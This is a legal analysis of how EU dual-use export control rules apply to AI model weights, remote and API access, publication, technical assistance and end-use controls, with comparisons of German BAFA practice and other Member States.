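| Pathogens and toxins | Viruses, bacteria and toxins in 1C351 | 1E001 | An unpublished production method for a listed virus |
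| Chemical weapons | Precursors in 1C350 and production equipment in 2B350 | 1E001, 2E001, 2E002 and 2E301 | Unpublished design details of a listed reaction vessel |
| Nuclear weapons | Reactors in 0A001 and isotope separation plant in 0B001 | 0E001 | Design data for a listed enrichment plant |
| Missiles | Space launch vehicles in 9A004 and sounding rockets in 9A104 | 9E001, 9E002 and 9E101 | An unpublished method for making a listed rocket stage |

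None of these entries describes a general-purpose model. A biologist or a criminal might use such a model to plan experiments on a listed virus, but its weights are not information about that virus in particular. Like an encyclopaedia, a model trained on text about all subjects is not "directly associated" with an enrichment plant, even under the broader nuclear test.

Specialised models can come closer to Annex I entries than general-purpose models do. Entry 9D103 covers software specially designed for modelling, simulating or integrating the design of listed launch vehicles and rockets. Engineers sometimes train a neural network on the results of slow physical simulations so that it can predict new results quickly. A network trained this way for a listed rocket, and exported with its code, would be close to what the entry describes. A network trained to run a listed enrichment plant could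 fall under the nuclear software or technology entries.

Tying controls to listed items also leaves gaps. Entry 1E001, for example, covers technology for the "development" or "production" of pathogens, not their "use". A model's advice on choosing a target or avoiding the police might be the most dangerous part of its answer without being technology for any listed item. Developers' tests for weapons-related risk therefore cannot determine a model's classification, because a model could fail one by giving a novice good general guidance and still contain nothing that section E describes.

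### When a model can output controlled technology

A model's answer can be controlled technology even if the model's weights are not. Entry 3E505 expressly includes 'process recipes', meaning the conditions and parameters for a particular step in making a chip. If a model supplies an unpublished recipe for a gate-all-around chip, the answer can meet the entry just as it could if a person had written it. The recipe must be correct, because one that doesn't work, however convincing, is not information necessary for production.

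If the model repeats a method from a freely available paper, the answer is in the public domain. A working method that the model puts together from public facts in twenty papers may not be in the public domain if nobody has published the method itself.

The argument for treating the weights as controlled begins with the point that information stored as a string of numbers can be "technology" even if the numbers mean nothing to a human reader. A compressed or encrypted manual is still a manual, although the recipient needs a program to read it. Annex I covers technical data recorded on many kinds of media, and entry 3E225 covers technology "in the form of codes or keys" that release the performance of certain frequency changers.

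The notes to 3E001 and 3E505 also give this argument some support. They deal with process design kits, software tools that a chipmaker supplies so that customers' designs suit its production process. The kits are exempt unless they include libraries implementing functions or technologies for certain listed items. The drafters evidently thought that a software tool could fall under a technology entry because of what it contained.

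But all of this concerns information already in the file, and a model may be able to work out information that the file does not contain. An engineer who could design a listed chip transfers technology when she explains the design to someone abroad, not merely by travelling there.

Annex I generally treats tools in the same way. Chip design software can produce new, unpublished layouts for gate-all-around chips. If the ability to output controlled technology were enough to make a tool controlled, 3E505 would already cover that software, and there would be little need for 3D006 with its additional conditions. The 2025 controls on peptide synthesisers took a similar approach to goods. These machines make short chains of amino acids for medicines and research, but Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) explains that they can also make peptides that raise biosecurity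 concerns. The EU responded by adding the machines to the list, rather than treating them as already listed because of what they could make.

A rule based on a model's abilities would also be hard to apply. Suppose a model gives a correct process recipe once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who cannot tell the correct answer from the other 999 gains very little, but a chipmaker with a test line might be able to find it. The same file would then count as containing the recipe for only one of them. Its status could also change after export if somebody discovered a better way to prompt the model.

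The better view is that weights can be controlled because they store copies of controlled information, but not merely because the model can work that information out. Some cases will be borderline, since a model may store only part of a document and fill the gaps by reasoning. An authority could then compare the model's answer with the original. Long matching passages or the same unusual values would suggest storage, while a different derivation of the same result would suggest reasoning.

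It is also unclear how much controlled information a model must contain to be controlled itself. Annex I has a rule against avoidance for goods. An unlisted product needs a licence if a listed component is its principal element and someone could feasibly remove that component or use it for other purposes. Authorities consider the component's quantity, its value and the know-how involved. By analogy, the controls would cover a small model built around a chipmaker's secret manuals but not a trillion-parameter model that had memorised one page.

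The analogy may be too generous to exporters, however, because the technology notes contain no such allowance. A single page with the right recipe can be "required" technology, even inside a very large file. Before sending its weights abroad, a careful company would check whether it had trained the model on unpublished technical documents about listed items. If so, the company could give the model the opening lines of those documents and see whether the model completed them. This could show that a licence is probably necessary, though it cannot prove that the weights contain no such material.

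### Models built for weapons

The EU Common Military List is the reference point for the national military lists. It accompanies Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP, a set of shared rules for arms exports, and Member States implement the list through their own laws.

A national list can lag behind the EU one. The German federal government's *Zweiundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2025) updated German law with changes that the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed in 2024. The EU's Common Military List, published on 6 March 2025, already included them, but the ordinance reached the German parliament only in November.

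The software category, ML21, covers software specially designed or modified for operating, maintaining, developing or producing listed military equipment. A network that recognises targets for a particular missile would be a clear example, provided that an authority accepts the network and its code as software. ML21 also names several kinds of software separately:

- software specially designed for military use and for simulating weapon systems or operational scenarios;
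- software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- software specially designed for military use in command, communications, control and intelligence;
- software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations.

A language model fine-tuned on an army's procedures to draft battle plans could fall under the command entry. A cyberattack model built for a military unit could fall under the last entry, so its exporter would have to consider the military list as well as 4D004. Another provision covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment, which could include a neural network that turned a commercial drone into a guided weapon.

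The technology category, ML22, covers technology "required" for activities such as developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed military items. If an authority decided that the missile's weights were not "software", it could consider them under ML22, since they are peculiarly responsible for the missile's ability to recognise its targets. Know-how for training the network could meet the same test. Bare weights are therefore less likely to escape control in a weapon system than in a general-purpose product.

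The customer's identity alone does not place the trillion-parameter model in either category. An army may buy the standard version to summarise documents, or even to help plan operations, without changing what the company designed. If the company then adapts the model to the army's command system, the adapted version needs its own classification. If the army adapts the model after delivery, the company has still exported only the standard version, although an authority that knew of the plan might intervene under Article 4.

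## When a transfer of weights, remote access or know-how counts as an export

Article 3 requires a licence for a listed item only when it is exported. If Annex I listed the trillion-parameter model's weights, the company could still run, copy and further train them inside the EU without a licence. It would therefore need to know which of its plans count as exports.

### What Article 2 covers

Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defines export to include the "transmission of software or technology by electronic media" to "a destination outside the customs territory of the Union", and "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people, companies or partnerships outside that territory. Sending a file to a server outside the territory is therefore an export even if nobody there opens it,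 and giving people outside the territory access to a file can be an export even if the file stays on a server in Paris. A telephone call can also be an export if the technology is "described over a voice transmission medium".

The exporter is whoever "decides to transmit" the material or to make it available. This is normally the company, not the network operator that carries the data. If the export contract gives a foreign business the right to dispose of the item, the exporter is the contracting party in the EU. A European laboratory that trains a model for an American parent is therefore the exporter when it sends the parent the weights, even if the parent owns them. An employee who carries the file abroad in personal baggage can be the exporter only if the rules for shipments and electronic transfers identify nobody else.

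Article 2 does not explain what counts as making something available. The German authority BAFA does so in *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)*, its guidance on intangible transfers. Someone must deliberately make it technically possible to access the technology from outside the EU, and as a result no longer be able to control or prevent later access. Nobody has to download anything. The guidance is not legally binding, and other Member States may read Article 2 differently.

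The table shows how these rules apply to the company's plans. An API is an interface that lets customers' programs send questions to the model and receive answers.

| Act | Is it an export? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file to a US data centre | Yes | Very |
| Storing it encrypted on a foreign cloud | Yes, in BAFA's view | Fairly, in Germany; less so elsewhere |
| Letting staff abroad log in to a server in the EU | Yes, if they can open or copy the file | Fairly; unclear if they can only run the model |
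| Letting a foreign employee read the file inside the EU | No, but it may be technical assistance | Fairly |
| Selling answers to customers abroad through an API | Possibly | Unsettled; the risk is highest in Germany |
| Publishing the weights online | Yes, the first time | Fairly, in Germany; less so elsewhere |
| Moving the file to another Member State | No | Very, but a licence may still be necessary in narrow cases |

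### Foreign servers and encrypted copies

BAFA treats moving data to a server abroad as an export, like posting a sealed parcel abroad for storage, even if the company controls the server and nobody else can open the file. Each later save to the same server is another export, so a company that uploaded a new version of the weights every week would export every week. BAFA accepts a single licence for the first move and the later saves.

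In *Software in der Exportkontrolle*, a guide from the Stuttgart chamber of commerce, Belkaceme (2023) reaches the same result for a German company that uploads listed software to a server in Singapore. She adds that US export rules often apply as well when a company distributes software through servers in the United States. A company that stores weights in a US data centre could therefore need to check US law before sending them on.

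BAFA does not count an email as an export merely because it travels through a third country, but it does count permanent storage there. The same reasoning should apply to a weights file sent from Paris to Warsaw through Switzerland.

For BAFA, encryption does not change whether a transfer counts as an export, though it may help with compliance as a security measure. The wording of Article 2 supports this view, because transmission requires a destination but not a recipient who can read the file. The opposing argument is that encryption reduces the risk, because the foreign cloud operator can't use the 2 terabytes of data it holds if the company keeps the key in the EU.

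Recital 11 of the Regulation calls for general or global licences, or harmonised interpretations, for certain transmissions, "such as transmissions to a cloud". The mention of licences suggests that legislators saw cloud uploads as exports that needed an easier procedure, though harmonised interpretations could also define exports more narrowly. The European Commission reports that it discussed intangible transfers and the definition of "exporter" with Member States in 2024, but the guidelines it published that year covered surveillance products and licensing statistics. A company that stores encrypted weights abroad should therefore ask its own authority before relying on another country's practice.

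It may also be unclear who the exporter is. BAFA usually treats the cloud customer as the exporter, since the customer can at least ask where the provider keeps the data. If the customer does not know that the data has moved or where the servers are, the provider is the exporter, because it alone controls the move. A frontier developer could rarely claim not to know where the servers that run its model are, since it chooses those data centres carefully, but it might know less about where a provider keeps automatic backups.

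### Logging in from abroad

Under the reading of BAFA, Germany's export control authority, a company exports model weights when it gives a colleague in Toronto permission to open the file on a server in Paris. BAFA's own examples include a foreign subsidiary with access to the company intranet, a partner in a joint project and the company's own employees on business trips. BAFA looks at where the person who controls the access rights is, and the server's location is generally irrelevant. The company could therefore also be exporting if it granted access from Germany to weights it had already moved to the United States.

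An administrator's permissions matter more than the login. If an administrator abroad has unrestricted access to the whole network, BAFA treats this as an export. It does not if the company does not intend the administrator to see listed material and uses effective safeguards to prevent it. BAFA also considers how much listed material the network holds and how easily somebody could identify it. These factors help a manufacturer with a few controlled drawings among millions of files more than an AI company whose servers exist mainly to run the controlled file.

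The colleague in Toronto could therefore restart a failed server without receiving an export, if the account could not open or copy the weights. If the account could query the model but not reach the weights file, the case would resemble API access.

If a hacker breaks in from abroad, the company has probably not exported anything, even if its security was poor, because it did not deliberately give the hacker access. The hacker better fits the definition of an exporter, having decided to send the file abroad.

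### Foreign employees inside the EU

When a Brazilian engineer opens the file in Munich, both the engineer and the file are inside the customs territory, so neither part of the definition of electronic export applies. *Nutzung von Cloud-Diensten im Kontext des Außenwirtschaftsrechts* (2025), a leaflet from the university in Magdeburg (OVGU), sets a broader test for cloud services, under which an export occurs when people "from" third countries can access the material. Read literally, this would include the engineer in Munich. BAFA's test is whether access is possible from outside the EU, which is closer to Article 2.

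The university's approach may still be a sensible internal warning, because the legal position can change quickly. If the engineer flies to São Paulo and can still open the file there, the company is exporting it by making it available outside the EU. Taking a copy there on a laptop is also an export. If the engineer lives in Brazil and is only visiting Munich, showing them the file may count as technical assistance.

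### Selling answers without releasing the file

BAFA's guidance on software as a service treats the right to use listed software as equivalent, in practice, to possessing it. A supplier therefore makes a program available when a customer abroad can use it at any time, even if nobody can download it. BAFA makes an exception for software that only encrypts the connection between the service and its user. Under this approach, selling API access to customers outside the EU is probably an export if the weights and their code are "software".

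But an API does not fit BAFA's general test well, because the company keeps the weights and can still cut off a customer. BAFA's examples of software as a service include bookkeeping and word processing, where using the program gives a customer most of what they would want from owning it. Having a frontier model's weights gives the holder much more than using the model through an API does.

The case for control is even weaker if the weights are "technology", because the customer receives answers calculated from the weights but never gets access to the information in the file. The better reading is that ordinary API access does not export the weights. A company in Germany would still take a serious risk by relying on this reading without asking BAFA. Installing the model in a foreign customer's data centre is a much clearer case of export, because the file itself leaves the EU.

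A model's answers need a separate check because they may contain listed technology. BAFA says that sending listed results to a user may be technical assistance. It decides case by case whether the service provider, the person who uploaded the software or the person who entered the data is responsible.

Customers of an AI service can also be exporters. If a German chipmaker pastes an unpublished, listed process recipe into a chatbot that runs on a US server, it exports technology to the United States. Under BAFA's guidance, it does not matter whether the server keeps a copy.

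### Publishing the weights

Putting the file online for anyone to download makes it available to people outside the EU. If the hosting service keeps it on foreign servers, the upload is also a transmission. It is doubtful that the public-domain exclusion helps at this point, because the weights are not public until the company releases them. BAFA's settled practice is to treat the first publication of research results covered by Annex I as an export, with a possible exception for work that appears only in print in Germany.

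BAFA looks at an item's status at the time of the transfer, so it treats weights as non-public when a company first makes them available for download. One could object that the weights become public at the same moment as foreigners can download them, so the company never gives anyone abroad a non-public file. Oddly, though, a company would then need a licence to send listed weights to one laboratory abroad but not to send them to everybody.

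BAFA cites a 2013 judgment in which the Dutch district court of Noord-Holland also read the exceptions narrowly. The case concerned the export of two technical documents about the H5N1 bird flu virus and how it could be altered. The court held that work based on public sources and methods is not automatically public, because it may contain new findings. By the same reasoning, weights trained entirely on public web pages would not be public before their release. However, a district court's judgment does not settle the question for other Member States.

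If the company sends the weights to an outside tester in India a month before publishing them, that transfer is an export, and publishing the weights later does not change that.

### Moving weights between Member States

Article 11 requires a licence to send model weights from Paris to Warsaw if they are listed in Annex IV. Listing weights in Annex I alone would not trigger that requirement, because Annex IV is a separate, shorter list. Belkaceme therefore treats uploading listed software to a cloud server in another Member State as normally not requiring a licence. If the company uploading the software also lets users in Singapore open it on that server, giving them access is an export.

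Article 11 also lets a Member State require a licence for other items, to stop exporters from avoiding its controls by sending them through a neighbour. At the time of the transfer, three conditions must all apply:

- the company or the authority knows that the final destination is outside the EU;
- a direct export there would need a licence, and no general or global licence covers it;
- the item will not undergo "processing or working", as customs law defines it, in the receiving state.

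The third condition is hard to apply to weights because customs law developed the concept for physical goods, such as cloth that a factory turns into shirts. Rounding the weights to 4 bits in Warsaw before sending them to Brazil would probably be too minor a change to count. Several months of further training might count, but the concept gives little guidance on where to draw the line.

Even when a transfer needs no licence, the contract, invoice or other relevant commercial document must state clearly that the listed item is subject to control if it leaves the EU.

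### Know-how on calls and in people's heads

The partner abroad wants the company's engineers to explain how to train a similar model. If Annex I also listed the technology for doing so, emailing the partner a written training procedure would be an export, and Article 3 would require a licence whatever the partner intended to do with the model.

The wording of Article 2 points to the same result for a video call, because the engineers describe the technology over a voice transmission medium. BAFA, however, counts a transfer as an export only if the exporter holds the knowledge in recorded form, such as on paper or a drive. Under this approach, an engineer who reads the written procedure aloud exports it, but one who explains it from memory provides technical assistance, which has much less strict rules.

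BAFA's distinction has some support in the Regulation, which expressly includes help by telephone in its definition of technical assistance. If every technical conversation by telephone were also an export, that part of the definition would add little for listed technology. But Article 2 does not require the speaker to have the technology in writing. BAFA's approach also makes the result depend on whether the engineer has notes, even if the partner learns the same thing. A company outside Germany would be safer treating a planned call about listed technology as an export. If the engineer flies to the partner and explains the procedure in a meeting room, the engineer uses no transmission medium, and the rules on technical assistance apply.

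Article 2 defines technical assistance as technical support for activities such as development, manufacture, testing and repair, or any other technical service, including consulting. The rules apply to assistance provided from the EU into a third country, by EU residents while in a third country, or by EU residents to a third-country resident temporarily in the EU.

Article 8 applies much the same rule as Article 4 to technical assistance with listed items. The provider needs a licence only if the authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for one of the Article 4 uses (weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes). A provider that knows of such a use must notify the authority and, in Germany, wait for its decision before providing the assistance. BAFA does not impose a general duty to investigate, but a company can't ignore obvious signs of such a use, and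 what its employees know counts as the company's knowledge.

If the partner is a Brazilian hospital group building a medical model, the engineers would therefore not need a licence under Article 8 to advise it. If they learned that the model was for a missile programme covered by Article 4, the company would have to notify the authority. If the partner were in Canada, Article 8 would not apply, because it exempts help provided in or into nine destinations, or to their residents: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States.

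Article 8 also exempts the following kinds of help:

- passing on information that is in the public domain or is basic scientific research;
- help from Member States' authorities as part of their official tasks;
- help for a Member State's armed forces as part of their assigned tasks;
- help for certain purposes under the missile control regime;
- the minimum help necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that already has an export licence.

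The last exemption would let the company help a licensed customer to run the weights, but not to train their successor.

Article 8 still covers an engineer who lives in the EU and spends a month advising a laboratory abroad. An engineer who resigns and moves there permanently is no longer resident in a Member State and no longer gives advice from the EU, and so falls outside the Regulation's definition of a provider of technical assistance. National law may go further, and BAFA notes that some German rules also apply to German citizens living abroad. The departing engineer would still need a licence to take listed technical documents along, since that would be an export.

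Annex I in its current form probably does not list general-purpose models, so Article 8 covers help with training one only where a Member State has extended the rule under Article 8(4). Seven have done so, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026): Croatia, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and, for the Flemish Region only, Belgium. The Dutch measure bans assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction or missiles that can deliver them, and does not mention the other military uses in Article 4.

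The note records "no" for Germany, but Germany has separate national rules on technical assistance. BAFA explains that some of these can cover unlisted know-how passed on in a form other than speech, such as source code or a formula, if it is connected with one of the specified weapons or military uses. Another rule covers help with certain listed surveillance items, including the intrusion systems and software discussed earlier. An engineer who helps a customer in a third country outside the nine close partners to operate such a system may need a licence even if no weapons programme is involved.

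### Research partners and visiting researchers

Universities face these questions more often than most companies because they routinely exchange staff and unpublished results. Recital 13 therefore includes a call for guidance suited to research. The European Commission's 2021 recommendation for research organisations covers compliance programmes, which are internal procedures for finding out, before a collaboration starts, what an organisation will share, with whom and for what purpose.

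BAFA's suggested questions for assessing a visiting researcher include which institution is sending them, what exactly they will work on, whether they will see non-public knowledge, and whether the results could have a military use. For an AI laboratory, the question about non-public knowledge is probably the most revealing. A visitor who studies published models needs little scrutiny, but one who can browse the laboratory's records of failed training runs may learn much of its know-how without formal teaching. According to BAFA, letting someone operate a computer that stores sensitive information may count as technical assistance.

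Whether Article 8 applies depends on a person's residence, not their nationality. BAFA gives the example of an Iranian citizen who lives permanently in Australia and comes to Germany for a year of doctoral research. Article 8 does not apply, because Australia is an exempt country. Under one German rule, however, a person whose residence in Germany is limited to five years or less still counts as a foreigner. A researcher on a fixed-term permit may therefore need a closer check than a permanent resident.

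Collaboration with industry makes it harder to rely on the exemption for basic research. BAFA generally regards a project as applied research if an industrial partner takes part in it or funds it. Warning signs include a partner's right to review publications in advance or to use the results exclusively. BAFA also assesses each activity separately. In one of its examples, a visiting scientist spends most of the time on basic soil research and a fifth of it improving a listed instrument. The exemption can cover the soil research but not the work on the instrument.

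A university that studied why neural networks generalise while helping a company train a listed model would have to separate the work in the same way. Visitors could join the theoretical study under the exemption, but their access to the company's unpublished training methods would need a separate assessment. If they could still use their accounts to open listed technical documents after leaving the EU, the university would be exporting those documents.

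## End-use controls on unlisted models: Articles 4 and 5

Annex I probably does not list the trillion-parameter model, so the company can normally send the weights abroad without a licence. Articles 4 and 5 can still require a licence for a particular sale. They apply only to exports, so it is unclear whether they cover API access, which may not count as an export.

### The uses that Article 4 covers

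Article 4(1) of the Regulation lists three kinds of use, one of which is use "in connection with" chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at almost any stage from development to dissemination. This control applies to every destination outside the EU, including close partners such as Canada. The wording is broad enough to cover a model that only helps weapons scientists plan their experiments.

Article 4 also covers detecting and identifying chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a defensive use can fall within it. If a Canadian civil defence agency bought the weights to help recognise nerve agents, the company exporting them would, on the article's wording, have to notify its authority, which could then decide that no licence was necessary. For missiles that can carry these weapons, the article covers only development, production, maintenance and storage.

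Article 4 also covers a "military end-use", but only if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo. This condition is still met if a buyer in an embargoed country wants the weights delivered to rented servers in Malaysia.

The remaining use is as parts or components of listed military items that were exported unlawfully from a Member State. This control applies even without an arms embargo. Suppose a dealer ships military drones out of Italy without a licence, and their new operator asks the company for a model to run on them. The words "parts or components" suit hardware better than a file, but an authority could reasonably apply them to weights that the drone needs to work. The current text covers military items that left any Member State unlawfully, while the previous regulation covered only those that left the exporter's own Member State.

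### What counts as a military end use

The Regulation defines "military end-use" much more narrowly than the everyday phrase. It means one of the following:

- incorporation into items on the Member States' military lists;
- use of "production, test or analytical equipment", or components for it, to develop, produce or maintain such items;
- use of unfinished products in a plant that produces such items.

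A model built into a listed weapon is the easy case. If a customer in an embargoed country plans to load the standard weights onto a listed military drone, it intends to incorporate them into a military item. (If the company itself adapted the model for the drone, the military list would probably apply instead.)

Using the model to design a weapon is harder to classify, because a file of weights is not obviously "equipment". A server delivered with the model installed fits the wording quite well if an arms maker will use it to analyse test firings. An authority might call separately delivered weights a component of the customer's analytical equipment, but this stretches the wording.

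In *The European Union Dual-Use Items Control Regime*, a commentary on the previous regulation, Michel, Caponetti and colleagues (2020) also read the equipment rule as covering only items that make a functional contribution to developing, producing or maintaining military items. On their reading, the rule excludes items with a wide range of applications and no essential influence on the process, such as lubricants and electric wiring. A language model that an arms maker's engineers use only to tidy up their reports is comparable to a lubricant. But if the model proposes the shape of a missile's fins and checks the result, it makes a functional contribution, however many other uses it has.

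The rule on unfinished products could matter for base models, which developers train further before use. An arms maker might buy general weights and turn them into a targeting system, much as it might buy a metal blank and machine it. Michel and colleagues interpret "plant" as production facilities that serve military production at least in part, so a factory that also makes civilian goods could qualify. It is unclear whether a data centre where engineers fine-tune a model is such a plant. The incorporation rule would often apply anyway, since the finished weights end up in the weapon.

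An army's use of a chatbot for logistics mostly falls outside the definition. When the army uses it to order food, plan lorry routes or draft letters, it is not incorporating the model into a listed item or producing anything. But a model that diagnoses faults in tank engines from sensor readings helps to maintain military items and may count as analytical equipment.

This definition leaves some odd gaps. If officers paste intelligence reports into a standard model on an office server and ask it to suggest targets, none of the definition's three parts clearly applies unless the model is connected to a listed command system, although this use is far more dangerous than diagnosing an engine. Knowledge of how to train a model is also hard to fit into the definition, because it is neither equipment nor an unfinished product. The phrase "in connection with" avoids most of these problems for nuclear,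 chemical and biological weapons.

Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI proposes widening military end-use controls to certain high-risk destinations and end users where there is a risk of misuse or diversion. He also recommends that states specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, and gives integration into fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. A rule based on the end user would cover sales to an army for targeting, but it would also hold up sales for harmless uses, such as ordering meals, unless the authority could approve them quickly.

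### Which embargoes count, and the position of China

Under Article 4, an arms embargo is one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. Brockmann's summary of end-use controls mentions only UN embargoes, so an EU exporter who relied on it would miss some countries. Michel and colleagues counted 19 embargoed countries in March 2020, including Russia, Iran, Myanmar and China. An exporter needs a current list and must also check sanctions, which can prohibit a sale that would only need a licence under Article 4.

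China's place among the 19 is open to challenge. According to the EU Sanctions Map, an official database, the measures stem from a political declaration that the European Council made in Madrid on 27 June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. The European Council, made up of heads of state or government, is a different body from the Council, where ministers meet. Read literally, its declaration is neither a decision nor a common position of the Council. An exporter could therefore argue that no sale to China can meet the military end-use test.

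The counterargument is that the EU and its Member States have treated the measure as an arms embargo for decades, and it would be strange if the main EU rule on military end use excluded it. Michel and colleagues include China without discussing the point. However, CECC's *Madrid Declaration of June 27, 1989 (English Text)*, a page from a US commission that monitors China, describes the embargo as a single sentence in a policy document, which no European government can effectively use to stop arms sales.

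Member States have no common answer on the embargo's scope either. According to the Government of Sweden's *Sanctions against China*, the EU has no detailed common definition of "arms embargo", so each Member State interprets the measure under its own laws and procedures. SIPRI gives the same explanation on its page about the embargo and adds that a state may choose to include everything on its national munitions list.

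In response to questions from the news programme *Nieuwsuur* about exports to China, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) described its policy as country-neutral and case by case. It weighs the exporter, the goods, the end user, the destination and the stated use, and considers the arms embargo as one factor. This describes how the ministry decides on licences, but does not settle whether Article 4 requires one.

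The literal wording strongly supports excluding China. But a company that wants to sell weights to a Chinese arms maker should ask its own national authority rather than rely on that reading, because the authority may disagree and another Member State's answer would not protect the company. This doubt does not affect sales connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for which Article 4 does not require an embargo.

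### Informed, aware or suspicious

Whether an intended use creates a duty for the exporter depends on what the exporter knows and, in part, on where it is established.

If the authority has informed the company that the weights "are or may be intended" for one of the Article 4 uses, the company needs a licence. The Regulation does not prescribe how authorities inform companies. Michel and colleagues found practices ranging from individual letters to general notices in a state's official journal. The Flemish authority typically sent a registered letter with reasons, although an email or even a telephone call would have been legally enough. The Czech authority wrote privately to a single exporter but used its public website when it could not tell how many exporters a measure would affect.

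This route works only if the authority knows about the sale in advance. Brockmann points out that enforcing controls on electronic transfers requires special methods, such as audits that use digital forensics. But by the time an audit finds the transfer, the customer already has the file.

A company that is itself "aware" of a covered use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. For this duty, the Regulation says only "are intended", without "or may be". The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the Commission issued as a recommendation the same month, explain that awareness means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so the mere possibility of misuse isn't enough. The guidelines cover surveillance products but treat awareness as the same concept in Article 4.

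They also warn that awareness "cannot be assimilated to passivity". An exporter has to take steps to learn enough to assess the risk, so a sales team cannot protect the company by never asking what a customer wants the weights for. The guidelines do not specify how much inquiry is enough.

Article 4 sets no deadline for the authority's decision after a notification. The Commission proposed a limit of 20 working days during the drafting of the earlier regulation, but the proposal did not win enough support in the Council, according to Michel and colleagues. If a model loses much of its commercial value within a year, a long wait may cost its developer almost as much as a refusal.

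Article 4(3) lets a Member State require a licence if the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that an item is or may be intended for a covered use. The exporter must then apply without waiting for the authority to contact it. Member States differ on whether to use this option, as the May 2026 information note in the Official Journal of the European Union shows.

| Licence required on suspicion under Article 4(3)? | Member States |
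|---|---|
| Yes (16) | Austria, Belgium (partially), Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden |
| No (11) | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain |

Belgium's entry is partial because only the Flemish and Walloon Regions have the rule. Bulgaria answered yes, but the provision it notified refers to the conditions of Article 4 without mentioning suspicion. The 2020 commentary gives a different answer for nine countries, so exporters shouldn't rely on older tables.

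The difference matters most when authorities try to hold an exporter responsible. Under the awareness rule, according to Michel and colleagues, they must prove both that the end user was involved in a weapons programme and that the exporter knew. Under a suspicion rule, the exporter is responsible for judging the risk. A prosecutor could point to warning signs in the company's emails, which is usually easier than proving what its staff knew.

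To help exporters judge their grounds for suspicion, Michel and colleagues reproduce questions from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Some apply easily to weights, such as whether the customer has ties to the military, avoids giving an end-use statement, rejects the usual training or offers an unusually high price, but those about packaging, shipping routes and spare parts do not. A developer could replace these with questions such as whether the customer's servers suit its stated purpose, or why a logistics firm wants a version that answers questions about pathogens.

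### When a general model "may be intended" for a weapon

The company may worry that a copy of the weights could eventually reach an unknown person trying to make a biological weapon, and its tests might show that the model would give that person real help. That possibility alone probably does not mean the weights "may be intended" for a weapon.

The Regulation defines dual-use items as those that "can be used" for both civil and military purposes, while Article 4 refers to what items are or may be "intended" for, which depends on somebody's plans. The words "may be" are better read as allowing for uncertainty about those plans, such as when an authority has an unconfirmed report that a certain institute wants the weights for a missile. If "may be intended" meant "could be used", an ordinary lathe would meet the test in every sale, and the thresholds of Annex I would have little purpose.

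The Council's guidelines support this reading. They require a case-by-case assessment of the specific circumstances, under which a theoretical risk with no factual basis does not count as an intended use. But that passage explains "are intended" in the awareness rule of Article 5, so it is only indirect evidence of what "may be intended" means when an authority informs an exporter.

The argument is harder to make when many people download the weights. Suppose 5 million people download a model's open weights, and on average one in a million wants to build a weapon with it. The expected number of such people is 5, and if their intentions are independent, the chance that there is at least one is about 1 − e⁻⁵, or over 99%. The company could then be almost certain that somebody intends to misuse the weights, without knowing anything about that person.

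The better view is that Article 4 is not triggered when a developer is nearly certain that some unknown member of the public will put a model to a weapons use. Publishers of chemistry textbooks and makers of popular laboratory glassware could be just as certain about their own products, and nobody treats them as aware of a weapons use. Article 4 also expects Member States to share information about the "items and end-users concerned", which suggests that its drafters had identifiable recipients in mind. Test results showing what a model can do may still be a good reason for its developer to check known customers more carefully.

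If the authority learned that a particular weapons programme was waiting to download an open-weight model, it could inform the company before the release. The company cannot publish the file to everyone except that programme, so if publication counts as an export, as it does in Germany, the whole release would need a licence.

Article 4 also has no express exception for material in the public domain, although Article 8, on technical assistance, does. Because of this difference, a company might have to notify its authority before emailing openly published weights to a known missile programme. The company could argue that the public-domain exclusion in Annex I should apply here too, since it would make little sense to control unlisted technology more strictly than listed technology, and that a licence would change nothing when the programme can download the file itself. Still, a company that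 knew of the missile programme would be foolish to rely on these arguments without asking the authority first.

### One sale from Austria and from Germany

An engineering firm in a country under no arms embargo wants to buy a copy of the trillion-parameter weights to run on its own servers. The company selling them could be in Austria, which has a suspicion rule, or in Germany, which does not. The table shows the seller's position as it learns more.

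| What the company knows | Company in Austria | Company in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The firm designs bridges, and nothing looks unusual | No licence | No licence |
| The firm offers double the price, refuses training and will not state its purpose; its main client builds missiles that can carry nuclear warheads | Licence required, because there are grounds for suspicion | No licence requirement yet, but the company should find out more |
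| The firm writes that the model will help to design such a missile | Licence required | Company must notify BAFA, which decides whether to require a licence |
| The authority informs the company that the weights may be intended for the missile | Licence required | Licence required |

The German company in the second row does not have positive knowledge, so it has no duty to notify, but if it stops asking questions, BAFA may later argue that it deliberately avoided the answer. If it asks, the firm might reply that it wants the model for payroll, although paying double for a frontier model and refusing to let anyone install it would be unusual for that purpose. A German company that found the answer believable could go ahead unless BAFA intervened, while an Austrian company would have to consider whether the answer removed the grounds for suspicion.

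The German company would do best to describe the sale to BAFA voluntarily. An *Auskunft zur Güterliste*, an official opinion described in BAFA's general booklet on export control (BAFA, 2021), would not help, because it confirms that an item is not on the control lists but does not cover the customer's intentions. BAFA also does not normally issue this opinion for individual deals or for products that are not close to anything in Annex I, which probably rules out a general-purpose model.

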